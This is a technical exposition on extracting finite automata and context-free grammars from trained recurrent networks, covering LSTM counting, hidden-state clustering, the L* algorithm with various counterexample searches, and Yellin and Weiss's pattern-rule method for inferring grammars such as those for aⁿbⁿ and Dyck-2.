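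A GRU instead takes a weighted average of its old state and a proposed new one:

hₜ = zₜ ∘ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ∘ h̃ₜ.

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its previous state and a candidate state, both between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range. An Elman network squashes its state into the same range. Either can count up to some limit by using small steps, but at fixed precision it eventually runs out of distinct values. The steps also require exact intermediate gate values, which are hard to keep stable. An Elman network without the squashing can count with two units, one for increases and one for decreases, but such networks are notoriously hard to train.

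Weiss and colleagues trained LSTMs and GRUs with ten units on aⁿbⁿ, with n up to 100. The LSTM generalised well up to n = 256. The GRU wrongly accepted strings with one extra b as soon as n passed 38, well within its training range. Plots of the LSTM's cell values on 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's clearly showed it counting, even though it misclassified that string. The GRU's plots were much harder to interpret.

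The LSTM's errors came from drift in its counter. For example, if each a adds 0.99 and each b subtracts only 0.98, the counter stands at 1 instead of 0 after 100 of each, and one more b brings it to 0.02. This explains why the LSTM began to reject aⁿbⁿ and accept aⁿbⁿ⁺¹. A hand-built LSTM for aⁿbⁿ in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) avoids this drift by keeping its gates at their extremes.

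Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) found in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* that a single hidden unit is enough for Dyck-1, where the count can rise and fall many times. They also trained an eight-unit LSTM on six kinds of bracket that could interleave freely, so only the number of unclosed brackets of each kind mattered. Six of its units closely tracked these six counts. From a plot of the units' activations, a person can write a counter machine that adds one to a kind's count for an opening bracket, subtracts one for a closing one of the same kind, and accepts if every count ends at zero without ever going negative.

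Not every LSTM learns to count reliably. Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Precision, Stability, and Generalization*, trained LSTMs on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On aⁿbⁿcⁿ, average accuracy was 99.3% when the illegal strings were random, but 74.4% when they were near misses, such as strings with one b too many. An LSTM with random recurrent weights, in which only the classifier was trained, scored 93.1% on the random strings and 74.5% on the near misses. Training the whole network therefore did not improve average accuracy on near misses, although the best trained run reached 87.5%. In one plotted Dyck-1 network, the count rose through the opening brackets and collapsed at a closing one.

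Weiss and colleagues had also tested near misses on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and their LSTM scored 98.6%. But their test strings were at most about three times as long as the training strings, compared with more than twelve times in the later study. An LSTM can learn to count, but one has to check each network's counter before writing rules from it.

### Why counters fail with two kinds of bracket

Two counters record how many brackets of each kind are open, but not their order. Both counters equal one after ({ and after {(, yet only the first string can continue with }). Extra counters do not solve the problem, because the number of configurations still grows more slowly with length than the number of bracket sequences. A machine with k counters and |Q| states has at most |Q|(2n + 1)ᵏ configurations after n symbols, a bound that Weiss and colleagues used for palindromes. With two counters and one state,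 that is at most 441 configurations after 10 symbols, too few to distinguish the 1,024 possible sequences of 10 opening brackets.

Suzgun and colleagues found the same contrast. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, their LSTMs reached a median accuracy of 99.35% on two kinds of freely interleaved bracket but only 0.20% on Dyck-2. The small size of the Dyck-2 LSTMs probably contributed to their low accuracy. They had four hidden units, enough for only two levels of nesting in the hand-built design of Hewitt and colleagues. Plots of one Dyck-2 network suggested that it was counting in a complicated way that did not work. A network trained only to supply the last closing bracket also seemed to be counting, and it got every answer right.

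### Later networks with stacks

Newer designs make the stack more flexible but harder to read. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) describes the superposition stack, which Joulin and Mikolov introduced in 2015. Its controller assigns probabilities to push, pop and no action. The network computes the stack each action would produce and averages the three, weighted by those probabilities. The stack's items are vectors instead of symbols, so extracting an automaton would require clustering the stack's contents as well as the controller's states.

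These stacks also follow essentially one analysis of a string at a time, but recognising palindromes without a centre marker requires a machine to consider several possible midpoints. In *Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks*, DuSell (2023) therefore built a stack that efficiently simulates all runs of a pushdown automaton at once, which lets a network recognise any context-free language.

Recent research has focused more on what such networks can learn than on extracting their rules. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), 12 of the 19 LSTM runs that fit their training data also worked on much longer strings, all on tasks that a finite automaton can solve. The earlier networks that worked on much longer strings in harder tasks, such as reversing a string, had a stack or a tape. *StackTrans* (2025) adds stacks to the layers of a transformer, which processes all the symbols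 of a string in parallel. Plots of its stack actions on arithmetic problems show more pushing in early layers and more popping in later ones, but these averages are far from a set of grammar rules. Work that does extract rules, such as that of Slimi and colleagues on lattice automata, still produces finite-state machines.

Extracting a stack this way requires access to the network's internal values and, so far, a network designed with a stack. For an ordinary LSTM trained on Dyck-2, the remaining option is to cluster its hidden states, which gives a finite automaton.

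### When clusters merge or split states

Clustering can merge states that the network keeps apart. Suppose an LSTM counts depths from 0 to 10 and k-means groups its hidden states into eight clusters. Then some cluster must contain states from at least two depths, and a closing bracket may send those states to different clusters. In that case, whichever transition the automaton records will be wrong for some strings. Cohen and colleagues looked for such conflicts in their networks for regular languages and found none. They attribute this to the continuity of the network's update, which sends nearby states to nearby states.

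The opposite error is to split one state into several. If drift puts depth 3 at 3.0 in one string and 2.8 in another, clustering may treat them as different states. Minimisation merges them again if all their transitions agree, but a single wrong transition can keep them separate. Sun and colleagues chose the number of clusters, k, to minimise the average distance from each state to its cluster's centre, but the lowest achievable average never rises as k grows, so it can't show how many states the network has. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) found that when k was small, the extracted automaton's accuracy depended heavily on the initial hidden state, even for a network with perfect test accuracy.

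Dave, Giles and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network*, compared clustering with the query-based algorithm L* on 3,600 networks. When they stopped training early, L* sometimes returned automata with more than 100 states for two of the Tomita languages, while clustering stayed close to the correct number. On Dyck languages, many of the automata that L* extracted from LSTMs and GRUs did no better than chance. Those from clustering did better, though their accuracy still had a standard deviation of 7 to 17 percentage points between training runs.

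This comparison favours clustering if the goal is to recover the intended language. The researchers used clustering to build five automata per network and kept the one that did best on validation strings. But a half-trained network may follow an untidy rule that takes 100 states to describe.

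## Questioning the network and building a sequence of automata

Unlike clustering, the L* algorithm, which Dana Angluin published in 1987, does not need access to a network's hidden states or a guess at how many groups they form. It builds a DFA from the answers to two types of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA accepts exactly that language, and if it does not, the answer includes a counterexample, which is a string the DFA misclassifies. A trained network can answer a membership query by classifying the string. Equivalence queries are much harder to answer, and query-based extraction methods differ mainly in how they handle them.

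L* always proposes the smallest DFA that fits all the answers so far. Weiss and colleagues take this to mean that every state in the extracted DFA reflects something the network does, whereas a poor clustering can add unnecessary states. So when L* returned DFAs with more than 100 states for some half-trained networks, no smaller DFA could have reproduced those networks' answers.

### From next-symbol probabilities to yes or no

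A classifier answers membership queries directly. For a language model, Yellin and Weiss use the threshold rule described earlier, which accepts a string w₁…wₙ at threshold t if

P(wᵢ | w₁…wᵢ₋₁) ≥ t for every i, and P(end | w₁…wₙ) ≥ t.

Weiss and colleagues implement this rule by adding an artificial reject state, a vector that the network itself can never produce. The first symbol with a probability below t sends the network to that state, where it stays for the rest of the string. This turns a model trained only on correct strings into an acceptor.

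A threshold on the probability of whole strings would fail even for a language as simple as aⁿbⁿ. Suppose a language model has learned it almost perfectly. After each a, it predicts another a or the first b with a probability of about 1/2 each, and it then predicts the remaining b's and the end marker with near certainty. The string a¹⁰b¹⁰ therefore has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. If the model mistakenly gives the end marker a probability of 0.004 after aab, that incorrect string has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.004, or also about 0.001, and longer correct strings have far lower probabilities. No threshold on whole strings can separate the correct ones from aab, but a threshold t on the probability of each symbol can if it lies between 0.004 and 1/2.

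The right threshold t depends on how many symbols can legally come next, because the network divides the probability among them. Weiss and colleagues used 0.1 for aⁿbⁿ but 0.01 for Dyck-3 with three extra letters, where seven continuations are legal at every point. Changing t changes which strings are accepted, so the extracted grammar describes the network's behaviour at the chosen threshold.

### L* on a network that accepts aⁿbⁿ

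L* records the network's answers in an observation table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string and each column for an ending. The entry is 1 if the network accepts the beginning followed by the ending, and 0 otherwise. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, because some ending turns only one of them into an accepted string. The distinct rows in the upper part of the table become the states of the DFA. The lower part has a row for every one-symbol extension of the upper beginnings, and these rows determine the transitions.

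*Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) describes two checks that the table must pass before L* builds a DFA from it. The table is closed if every row in the lower part also occurs in the upper part. If a row is missing from the upper part, some transition would lead to a state that does not exist, so L* moves the row up. For example, if the language consists of ab repeated any number of times, it contains the empty string but not a, so the row for a has no match at first and L* moves it up. The table is consistent if any two upper beginnings with equal rows still have equal rows after adding the same symbol to both. If the new rows differ, the two beginnings belong to different states, and L* adds a column that separates them.

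Suppose a network accepts exactly aⁿbⁿ for n ≥ 1, and each counterexample is the shortest possible. The table starts with the empty string ε as its only upper row and only column. The network rejects ε, a and b, so the first DFA has one state and rejects everything. The counterexample is ab, and L* adds a and ab as upper rows. The rows for ε and a are equal, but appending b gives b, which the network rejects, and ab, which it accepts, so L* adds the column b.

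The second DFA has three states. It treats b like ε, because their rows are still equal, and so it wrongly accepts bab. With bab as the next counterexample, L* discovers that ε and b behave differently when ab follows, and adds the column ab:

| Beginning | ε | b | ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, ba, bab and all extensions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four different rows give a DFA with four states, which accepts only ab. The shortest string it misclassifies is aabb, so aa, aab and aabb join the upper part. The rows for aa and b are equal, but only aa can continue with bb, and this adds the column bb. Then the rows for a and aab are equal, but only a can continue with abb, and this adds the column abb:

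| Beginning | ε | b | ab | bb | abb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| aab | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab, aabb | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| all others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This DFA has six states and accepts ab and aabb. The next counterexample is aaabbb, which leads to a DFA with eight states. In general, the DFA for strings up to aⁿbⁿ has 2n + 2 states, including the reject state, and it always misclassifies aⁿ⁺¹bⁿ⁺¹, so L* never finishes. For a regular language, L* finishes in time polynomial in the size of the alphabet, the size of the smallest correct DFA and the length of the longest counterexample.

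### Searching the hidden states for a counterexample

The example required someone to know the shortest misclassified string, which nobody knows for a real network. The network has finitely many hidden states, but far too many to check. Practical methods therefore search for a counterexample and accept the DFA if they find none. Any counterexample they find is genuine, because they can check it by running the network, but a failed search does not prove that the DFA is correct.

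Weiss and colleagues divide the space of hidden states into cells, starting with a single cell. They then follow the network and the proposed DFA side by side, one symbol at a time. If their outputs differ after some string, that string is a counterexample.

A conflict can also arise when two strings u and v take the network to the same cell but the DFA to different states. Since the DFA is minimal, there is an ending s for which it accepts only one of the strings u + s and v + s. The researchers run the network on both strings. If its result differs from the DFA's on either one, that string is a counterexample. If the results match on both, the network also distinguishes u from v, so the cell is too coarse. A support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary with the widest possible margin, then splits the cell in two. Omlin and Giles's grid fixes every cell in advance, whereas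 this method adds a cell only when two strings show that an existing one is too coarse.

To save time, the search does not continue from a cell that it has already explored, and this can make it stop too early. For example, in the four-state DFA that accepts only ab, both b and aa lead to the reject state. If the network's hidden states after b and aa share a cell, there is no conflict. The search has already explored that cell from b, so it does not continue from aa, never reaches aabb and accepts the DFA.

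In the extended version of their paper, Weiss and colleagues describe two safeguards. When they first split the state space, they cut it along several units at once, usually ten, which gives up to 1,024 cells. They also test each DFA on a few extra strings, either one accepted and one rejected example or 100 random strings. With these safeguards, the DFAs they extracted from 500-unit GRUs trained on random ten-state languages had ten states on average and agreed completely with the networks. Without them, the DFAs had 2.5 states on average and agreed with the networks on only about 60% of strings.

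### Random samples and tests built from the automaton

If the hidden states are not available, one can test the DFA on random strings. Mayr, extending a 2018 paper written with Sergio Yovine, does this with a guarantee called *probably approximately correct* (PAC). The user chooses a tolerated error ε and a risk δ, and the i-th equivalence query tests

rᵢ = ⌈(i ln 2 − ln δ) / ε⌉

strings. If the DFA and the network disagree on more than a fraction ε of strings, the chance that all rᵢ samples miss the disagreement is less than (1 − ε) to the power rᵢ, which is at most δ/2ⁱ. Added up over all queries, the chance of ever accepting such a DFA is less than δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first query takes 74 strings and the tenth takes 199.

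A DFA can satisfy the guarantee without capturing any nesting, because the guarantee covers only the distribution from which the strings are drawn, and deeply nested strings are rare in most distributions. Suppose we pick a length from 0 to 10 at random, then pick each symbol at random from a and b. Only 3% of these strings belong to aⁿbⁿ, so a DFA that rejects everything is within the 5% tolerance, and it has about a 10% chance of passing the first query. A DFA that accepts only ab is wrong on 0.8% of the strings and would pass the third query, which uses 102 strings, 46% of the time.

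Since L* may never finish on an RNN, Mayr also limits the number of states or the length of the membership queries. A DFA at which the algorithm stops for this reason may have failed its last test, but the number of disagreements k among the r test strings still limits its error. With confidence 1 − δ, the error is below

(ln C(r, k) − ln δ) / (r − k),

where C(r, k) is the number of ways to choose k strings out of r. Three disagreements among 199 strings, for example, give a limit of 8.7%.

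An imperfect DFA can still be useful. Mayr trained an LSTM to recognise valid sequences of actions on a shopping website, and it made about one error in 16,000 test sequences. Yet it accepted a sequence in which a customer emptied the shopping cart and then bought its contents. Most of the extracted DFAs rejected that sequence, and the disagreement exposed the network's mistake.

A third way to search uses the structure of the proposed DFA. Muškardin (2024) takes this approach in *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, continuing work that began with a 2022 paper. Each test starts with a string that leads to a chosen state of the DFA, continues with random symbols, and ends with a string that helps to tell the DFA's states apart. The tests therefore reach states that purely random strings would rarely visit, but they give no PAC guarantee.

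This made a large difference on the third Tomita language, which excludes strings with an odd run of 1s followed later by an odd run of 0s. Both the hidden-state search and random sampling stopped at the correct five-state DFA. Muškardin's tests then found strings that the network and this DFA classified differently, although the network had classified all its training and validation strings correctly. The next two DFAs had 60 and 350 states. The five-state DFA described the intended language but did not exactly match the one the network had learned, so recovering the expected automaton can mean that the search stopped too early.

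### Balanced brackets and hidden mistakes

Weiss and colleagues used their two networks for balanced parentheses mixed with letters to compare the hidden-state search with random strings. The networks, a GRU and an LSTM with two layers of 50 units each, classified all of their roughly 44,600 training strings correctly and at least 99.9% of the test strings. Within the same 400 seconds, L* reached much deeper nesting with the hidden-state search:

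| Network | Search for counterexamples | Greatest depth reached | Agreement with network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | Hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| GRU | Random strings | 2 | 87.12% |
| LSTM | Hidden states | 8 | 99.98% |
| LSTM | Random strings | 3 | 94.19% |

For the LSTM, the hidden-state search found nine counterexamples in 47 seconds, and none contained a letter. Random sampling was slower because random strings over 28 symbols rarely contain correctly nested brackets. It needed 57.5 seconds for its second counterexample and 231.5 for its third, which was full of irrelevant letters. Clustering the hidden states with k-means, using up to 100 clusters, did worse than L* with the hidden-state search. It produced DFAs that roughly recognized balanced brackets to depth 3 but also accepted some unbalanced strings.

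The ninth of the GRU's ten counterexamples was a string of unbalanced brackets that the network accepted, a kind of mistake that random sampling did not reveal. After this counterexample, the DFA no longer described balanced brackets up to any fixed depth. Weiss and colleagues conclude that the GRU had overfitted to peculiarities of its training strings.

The email network had perfect test scores, but the extraction found that, besides 25.net, it also wrongly accepted 5x.nem and 2hs.net. Each took less than four seconds to find. However, the extraction did not produce a useful description of the network. After 178 seconds, L* constructed a DFA with 134 states whose classifications of the training strings were close to random, and it had not finished the next DFA when time ran out.

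### When the automata keep growing

If the network has learned a non-regular language well, extraction produces a sequence of DFAs that grow in a consistent pattern until time runs out. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM language model on aⁿbⁿ and extracted DFAs from it for 400 seconds. The last DFA was correct up to n = 20, which takes 42 states. Each counterexample took less than five seconds to find, but L* took 46, 54 and 63 seconds to build the last three DFAs. A faster version of L* might therefore help more than a faster search for counterexamples.

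If the network has learned the language badly, the DFAs also keep growing, but in large jumps. A GRU trained on Dyck-3 with three extra letters first gave 24 DFAs in 128 seconds, most of which added one new way of nesting brackets. After the next counterexample, the correctly nested string [([])], the DFA grew from 26 to 47 states and accepted some wrongly nested strings that the network also accepts.

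Extra time helps little in such cases. Weiss and colleagues trained 50-unit LSTMs on random ten-state languages over ten symbols, and the networks reached only 74% accuracy on their test strings. Raising the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds increased the average DFA's size from 116 to 810 states, but its agreement with the network on the training strings only from 85% to 90%. These target languages were regular, so a time-out alone does not show that a language is non-regular.

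An early finish also does not show that the language is regular. Yellin and Weiss found that extraction often stopped too soon on languages whose rules add several symbols at once, because neither L* nor the hidden-state search had considered long enough strings. If the search still had only one cell, they split it along ten units and started again. If that was not enough, they used the network's own predictions to generate strings, which contain nested brackets much more often than random strings do.

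Strings generated this way can be very long, and long counterexamples slow L* down. When Weiss and colleagues tried the same approach on their Dyck-3 network, the first counterexample had 57 symbols, and L* did not finish another DFA within the 400-second limit. When they limited counterexamples to ten symbols, they got 23 DFAs, but the last one accepted a string of only closing brackets, which the network rejects. A large jump in DFA size can therefore come from a long counterexample as well as from errors in the network.

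The user also has to decide when to stop. Yellin and Weiss set a limit of 1,000 seconds. Muškardin suggests limiting the number of rounds or states, or searching only part of the language, such as strings a grammar can produce in a limited number of recursive steps. When time runs out, Weiss and colleagues return the last DFA that L* proposed, which in their tests matched the network better than the automaton built from the cells. Yellin and Weiss keep the whole sequence, because they infer the grammar's rules from how each DFA grows into the next.

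## Inferring grammar rules from how the automata grow

The DFAs that L* proposes for aⁿbⁿ soon start to grow by the same step each time. Each contains the previous one plus two new states, which add one more a and one more b between the existing a's and b's. This step corresponds to the grammar rule S → a S b. Yellin and Weiss built their extraction method on this observation. They assume that each DFA extends the last by a small piece attached at a particular state, work out which pieces attach where, and translate the result into a context-free grammar.

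### Patterns and join states

Yellin and Weiss call the pieces *patterns*. A pattern is a small DFA with one start state and one exit state, and its language is the set of strings that lead from the start to the exit. The pattern for the single symbol a has two states and one transition. Larger patterns may branch or have loops in the middle, as in the pattern for an a followed by any number of b's and then a c.

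A pattern is *circular* if its start and exit are the same state, and a string can pass through it any number of times. Otherwise it is *non-circular*, and a string passes through it once. To guarantee this, a non-circular pattern must have no transitions out of its exit and no loops back to its start. For example, an a followed by any number of b's is not a pattern, because its exit would need a loop.

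A pattern is a tuple p = ⟨Σ, q₀, Q, x, δ⟩, where q₀ is the start state and x is the exit state. Let def(q) be the set of symbols that lead from state q to anything other than a reject state. A pattern must accept at least one string, and either q₀ = x, or def(x) is empty and only the empty string leads from q₀ back to q₀.

Two non-circular patterns can combine in two ways. *Serial composition*, p₁ ∘ p₂, merges the exit of p₁ with the start of p₂, so the result accepts a string of p₁ followed by a string of p₂. *Circular composition*, p₁ ∘ᶜ p₂, also merges the exit of p₂ with the start of p₁, forming a cycle. If p₁ accepts `(` and p₂ accepts `)`, the serial composition accepts only `()`, while the circular composition accepts the empty string, `()`, `()()` and so on. In both cases, the state where p₁ ends and p₂ begins is the *join state*. For brackets, this is the state between the opening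 and closing bracket, where nested material belongs.

### Three kinds of rule

A pattern rule set (PRS) consists of an alphabet, a set of patterns, a record of which patterns are composites and of which two parts, and a set of rules for growing a DFA. The rules have three forms, in which ⊕ means "with this piece attached at the join state":

1. Initial rule: ⊥ → pᴵ
2. Circular insertion: p →ᶜ (p₁ ⊙ p₂) ⊕ p₃, where p₃ is circular and ⊙ is either kind of composition
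3. Serial insertion: p →ˢ (p₁ ∘ p₂) ⊕ p₃, where p₃ is non-circular

An initial rule creates the first DFA, which is the pattern pᴵ. If pᴵ is circular, the rule can also attach pᴵ to the start state of a later DFA.

A circular insertion merges the start of p₃ with the join state of a copy of p. After passing through p₁, a string can go around p₃ any number of times before continuing with p₂.

With a serial insertion, the string may pass through p₃ at most once. Merging the exit of p₃ with the join state would allow repetition: a DFA for ab with another ab inserted in this way would accept aababb. The exit of p₃ therefore remains a separate state and receives copies of the transitions with which p₂ begins. Yellin and Weiss call these *connecting transitions*. If q is the join state and x₃ the exit of p₃, they are

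C = {(x₃, σ, δ(q, σ)) : σ is a possible first symbol of p₂}.

Either kind of insertion is possible only if no symbol leads somewhere from both q and q₀³, the start state of p₃. That is, def(q) and def(q₀³) must be disjoint. Otherwise the same symbol would lead from q to two states, and the automaton would no longer be deterministic.

A DFA can contain many copies of the same pattern, so the formalism also keeps a list of *enabled instances*. An instance is a pair (p, q), where p is a composite pattern and q is the state where one copy of p starts. It is enabled if the rules may attach something at its join state. After each insertion, the copies of p₁, p₂ and p₃ join the list if they are composite, so later insertions can nest patterns inside them.

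The language of a PRS is the union of the languages of all the DFAs its rules can generate. Each DFA is finite, but the rules can generate infinitely many of them, so the union can be a language that no DFA accepts.

### The rules for aⁿbⁿ and Dyck-2

Let A be the pattern for a and B the pattern for b. Two rules generate aⁿbⁿ:

⊥ → A ∘ B
A ∘ B →ˢ (A ∘ B) ⊕ (A ∘ B)

| DFA | New states | New transitions | Strings accepted |
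|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0, 1, 2 | 0 to 1 on a; 1 to 2 on b | ab |
| A₂ | 3, 4 | 1 to 3 on a; 3 to 4 on b; 4 to 2 on b | ab, aabb |
| A₃ | 5, 6 | 3 to 5 on a; 5 to 6 on b; 6 to 4 on b | ab, aabb, aaabbb |

The initial rule creates A₁, with start state 0, join state 1 and accepting state 2. The serial insertion then attaches a second copy of A ∘ B at state 1. This copy runs through state 3 to its exit, state 4, and the connecting transition from 4 to 2 copies the one from 1 to 2. The next copy attaches at state 3, the new copy's join state. The rule cannot apply at state 1 again, because that state already has an outgoing transition on a. The two rules therefore generate only one sequence of DFAs. With a reject state added, A₁, A₂ and A₃ are the DFAs that L* built for the same language.

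The same two rules work if A and B stand for longer expressions. For example, if A accepts a or b and B accepts c or d, the rules generate strings such as abdc and aabccd. Yellin and Weiss say that any two non-circular patterns will work, though under their condition on insertions the two must not begin with the same symbol.

Dyck-2 needs circular patterns because several balanced strings can appear side by side inside one pair of brackets. Let P be the circular composite of ( and ), and Q that of { and }. The PRS has two initial rules, ⊥ → P and ⊥ → Q, and four circular insertion rules, which attach P inside P, Q inside P, P inside Q and Q inside Q. The insertions need no connecting transitions, since each inserted pattern returns to the state where it started.

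Applying these six rules in different orders produces many different sequences of DFAs. The shortest sequence that covers all nesting up to depth 2 has six DFAs and applies each rule exactly once. The DFA for depth 10 is far larger, but growing it only repeats the same six rules. A network that handles brackets correctly at small depths may therefore give enough information to infer the whole grammar.

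### Recovering the rules from a sequence

Inference runs this process backwards. The first DFA gives the initial pattern. For every later pair of DFAs, Aᵢ and Aᵢ₊₁, the algorithm goes through these steps:

1. **Match the states.** Follow both DFAs from their start states, one symbol at a time. A state of Aᵢ₊₁ is old if some string leads to it and to a matching state of Aᵢ, and neither is a reject state. All other states are new, and so are all transitions with no counterpart in Aᵢ.
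2. **Find where the new piece starts.** This is the old state that has new outgoing transitions.
3. **Find where it ends.** If new transitions also lead into the starting state, the piece is circular and ends where it starts. Otherwise the exit is usually the new state with the connecting transitions.
4. **Find the pattern it was attached to.** If the piece starts at the start state of the DFA, it comes from an initial rule. If not, look for the enabled instance whose join state is the piece's starting state.
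5. **Record the rule** and enable the new instances.

In the step from A₁ to A₂ in the table, states 0, 1 and 2 are old, and states 3 and 4 are new. The new piece starts at state 1, the only old state with a new outgoing transition. No new transition leads into state 1, so the piece is non-circular. Its exit is state 4, because state 4 leads to state 2 on b, as state 1 does. The piece runs from state 1 through 3 to 4 and accepts ab.

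In A₁, however, no instance has a known join state yet, because nothing has shown where ab divides. When this happens, the algorithm looks for the only enabled, undivided instance that contains the piece's starting state somewhere other than at its own start or exit. Here that instance is the initial pattern, so state 1 becomes its join state. Both rules for aⁿbⁿ then follow from A₁ and A₂ alone.

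This step matters for longer patterns. If A₁ accepts only abcd, the split could come after the a, the b or the c. If the next DFA also accepts ababcdcd, a new copy has been attached after ab, so the brackets are ab and cd. The algorithm finds the brackets from the DFAs, whereas later methods such as da Silva and Yovine's must be given the opening and closing symbols in advance.

The exit can be hard to identify because L* always proposes the smallest possible DFA. Suppose a language allows either ab or cd inside ab, and the DFA already has ab inserted at state 1, as in A₂. If cd is now attached at the same state, its exit would lead only to state 2, on b, just like state 4. The smallest DFA merges this exit with state 4, so the only new state is the one between c and d. When the algorithm finds no new state with connecting transitions, it therefore takes as the exit the old state that has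 new incoming transitions but no new outgoing ones.

The host pattern is unique because no two enabled instances can share a join state. Yellin and Weiss prove this by induction over the rule applications, showing that two enabled instances either meet only at a start or exit state of at least one of them, or one lies entirely inside the other. In the second case, the larger instance's join state is at the edge of the smaller instance or outside it. A join state is never at the edge of its own pattern, so the two join states differ.

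### When the recovered rules are correct

The correctness theorem concerns sequences that have a *minimal generator*, which is a PRS that generates the sequence and has no parts to spare. Removing any rule would stop it from generating the sequence, and removing any symbol or pattern would stop it from being a PRS. Yellin and Weiss prove that a finite sequence of DFAs has at most one minimal generator, and that their algorithm finds it if it exists. The proof follows the steps above and shows that each one allows only one possible rule, because the new piece and the pattern it extends are both uniquely identifiable.

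The theorem does not guarantee that the sequence contains every rule of the language. If no DFA in a Dyck-2 sequence has round brackets inside curly ones, the minimal generator has no rule for that nesting.

It also does not show how the sequence would continue. A network that accepts aⁿbⁿ only up to n = 3 could produce the same A₁, A₂ and A₃ as one that accepts it for every n, so the algorithm would infer the same rules for both.

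The condition often fails because L* does not take patterns into account and is not designed to apply one rule at a time. Even when L* queried a perfect network for aⁿbⁿ, its first two DFAs did not fit the rules. Trained networks add further errors, and almost every sequence that Yellin and Weiss extracted contained some noise.

### Repairs for noisy sequences

Wrong pieces tend to be somewhat random and rarely occur twice, whereas a real rule of the language applies repeatedly. Yellin and Weiss's algorithm therefore first goes through the whole sequence of DFAs and counts how often each pattern appears as a new piece. It keeps the patterns that appear often enough, then goes through the sequence again and builds rules only where one valid pattern attaches to another. If a valid pattern turns out to be a composite, its parts become valid too. In their experiments, a pattern had to appear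 at least twice. Without this threshold too much noise got through, and with a higher one the algorithm often missed correct rules.

Voting works less well for patterns that occur only once per string. Suppose every string in a language consists of a balanced bracket string between one < and one >. The outer pair is part of the grammar, but it is never inserted repeatedly, so it gets too few votes.

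The method also counts votes for each pattern but not for how one pattern attaches to another. In a language where round and curly brackets must alternate, both bracket patterns get many votes, so a single faulty DFA that has round brackets directly inside round ones can add a wrong rule. To reduce errors and omissions, Yellin and Weiss suggest training several networks on the same language and keeping the rules that appear in a significant number of the runs. They note that these rules would still have to fit together into one grammar.

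L* can also add several pieces between one DFA and the next. The algorithm then looks for every old state with new outgoing transitions and treats each as the start of a separate piece. It assigns to each piece the new states and transitions reachable from its start without using an old transition. If the pieces do not overlap and no join state is ambiguous, the algorithm can process them in any order.

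Pieces that depend on each other are harder to separate, because a piece inserted into another new piece looks like part of it. Yellin and Weiss solved one common case. For example, L* may add a pair of round brackets with an optional run of a's inside in one step. The algorithm first treats this as a single pattern with a loop at its middle state. If a later DFA attaches another pair of brackets at that state, the state must be a join state. But the parts of a composite cannot have loops at their edges, so the loop cannot belong to either bracket. The algorithm therefore infers that L* applied two rules at once, one inserting the brackets and one inserting the run of a's, and corrects its records.

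The remaining fix deals with the first few DFAs, whose structure is often useless. The algorithm waits until it has a set of valid patterns, then reads the initial rules from the last DFA instead of A₁. Every enabled instance at that DFA's start state gives an initial rule. Yellin and Weiss add that the algorithm still misses a pattern that occurs only at the start of strings, and never as an insertion elsewhere, unless the vote threshold is minimal. It would therefore miss the outer pair < > here as well.

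### From pattern rules to a context-free grammar

Each pattern p gets a nonterminal Zₚ, with productions for the strings that the pattern accepts by itself. Such productions always exist, because every regular language has a context-free grammar. The rules of the PRS then add productions for nesting:

| Rule | Productions |
|---|---|
| Initial rule with non-circular pᴵ | S → Z_I |
| Initial rule with circular pᴵ | S → C_S; C_S → C_S C_S; C_S → Z_I |
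| Serial insertion | Zₚ → Z₁ Z₃ Z₂ |
| Circular insertion | Zₚ → Z₁ Cₚ Z₂; Cₚ → Cₚ Cₚ; Cₚ → Z₃ |

The nonterminals Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and Z_I belong to the patterns p₁, p₂, p₃ and pᴵ, respectively. The inserted piece goes between the two halves of its host. The C nonterminals allow any number of circular pieces in a row.

For aⁿbⁿ, the initial rule gives S → Z. The pattern A ∘ B accepts ab, which gives Z → a b, and the serial insertion gives Z → a Z b. Since S does nothing but turn into Z, the grammar is

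Z → a Z b | a b.

For Dyck-2 the result, with P and Q for the two kinds of bracket pair, is

```
S  → C
C  → C C | P | Q
P  → ( C1 ) | ( )
C1 → C1 C1 | P | Q
Q  → { C2 } | { }
C2 → C2 C2 | P | Q
```

This version omits the empty string, as do the Dyck languages in Yellin and Weiss's experiments. Their printed example lacks the productions P → and Q → { }, without which no derivation could end.

The symbols C, C1 and C2 have the same right-hand sides apart from their own names, so one symbol could replace all three. The construction keeps them apart because other languages need the distinction. If round and curly brackets must alternate and each pair contains at most one other pair, the grammar is

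```
S → P | Q
P → ( Q ) | ( )
Q → { P } | { }
```

Merging P and Q here would allow (()), which is not in the language. The construction therefore often gives more productions than necessary, and removing the extra ones is a separate step. The published code, tech-srl's *rnn_to_prs_cfg* (2021), outputs a grammar whose terminals stand for small automata, which it also prints. To get an ordinary grammar, the user has to replace each of these terminals with productions.

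Yellin and Weiss prove that the grammar generates exactly the language of the PRS. They trace a string through the sequence of DFAs that leads to its acceptance. Whenever a rule replaces a passage through p with a passage through p₁, p₃ and p₂, the corresponding production makes the same replacement in the derivation tree. At the end, the leaves of the tree list the same patterns as the path through the DFA, so the grammar can derive the string. The paper leaves the converse, that every string the grammar generates is in the language of the PRS, to the reader.

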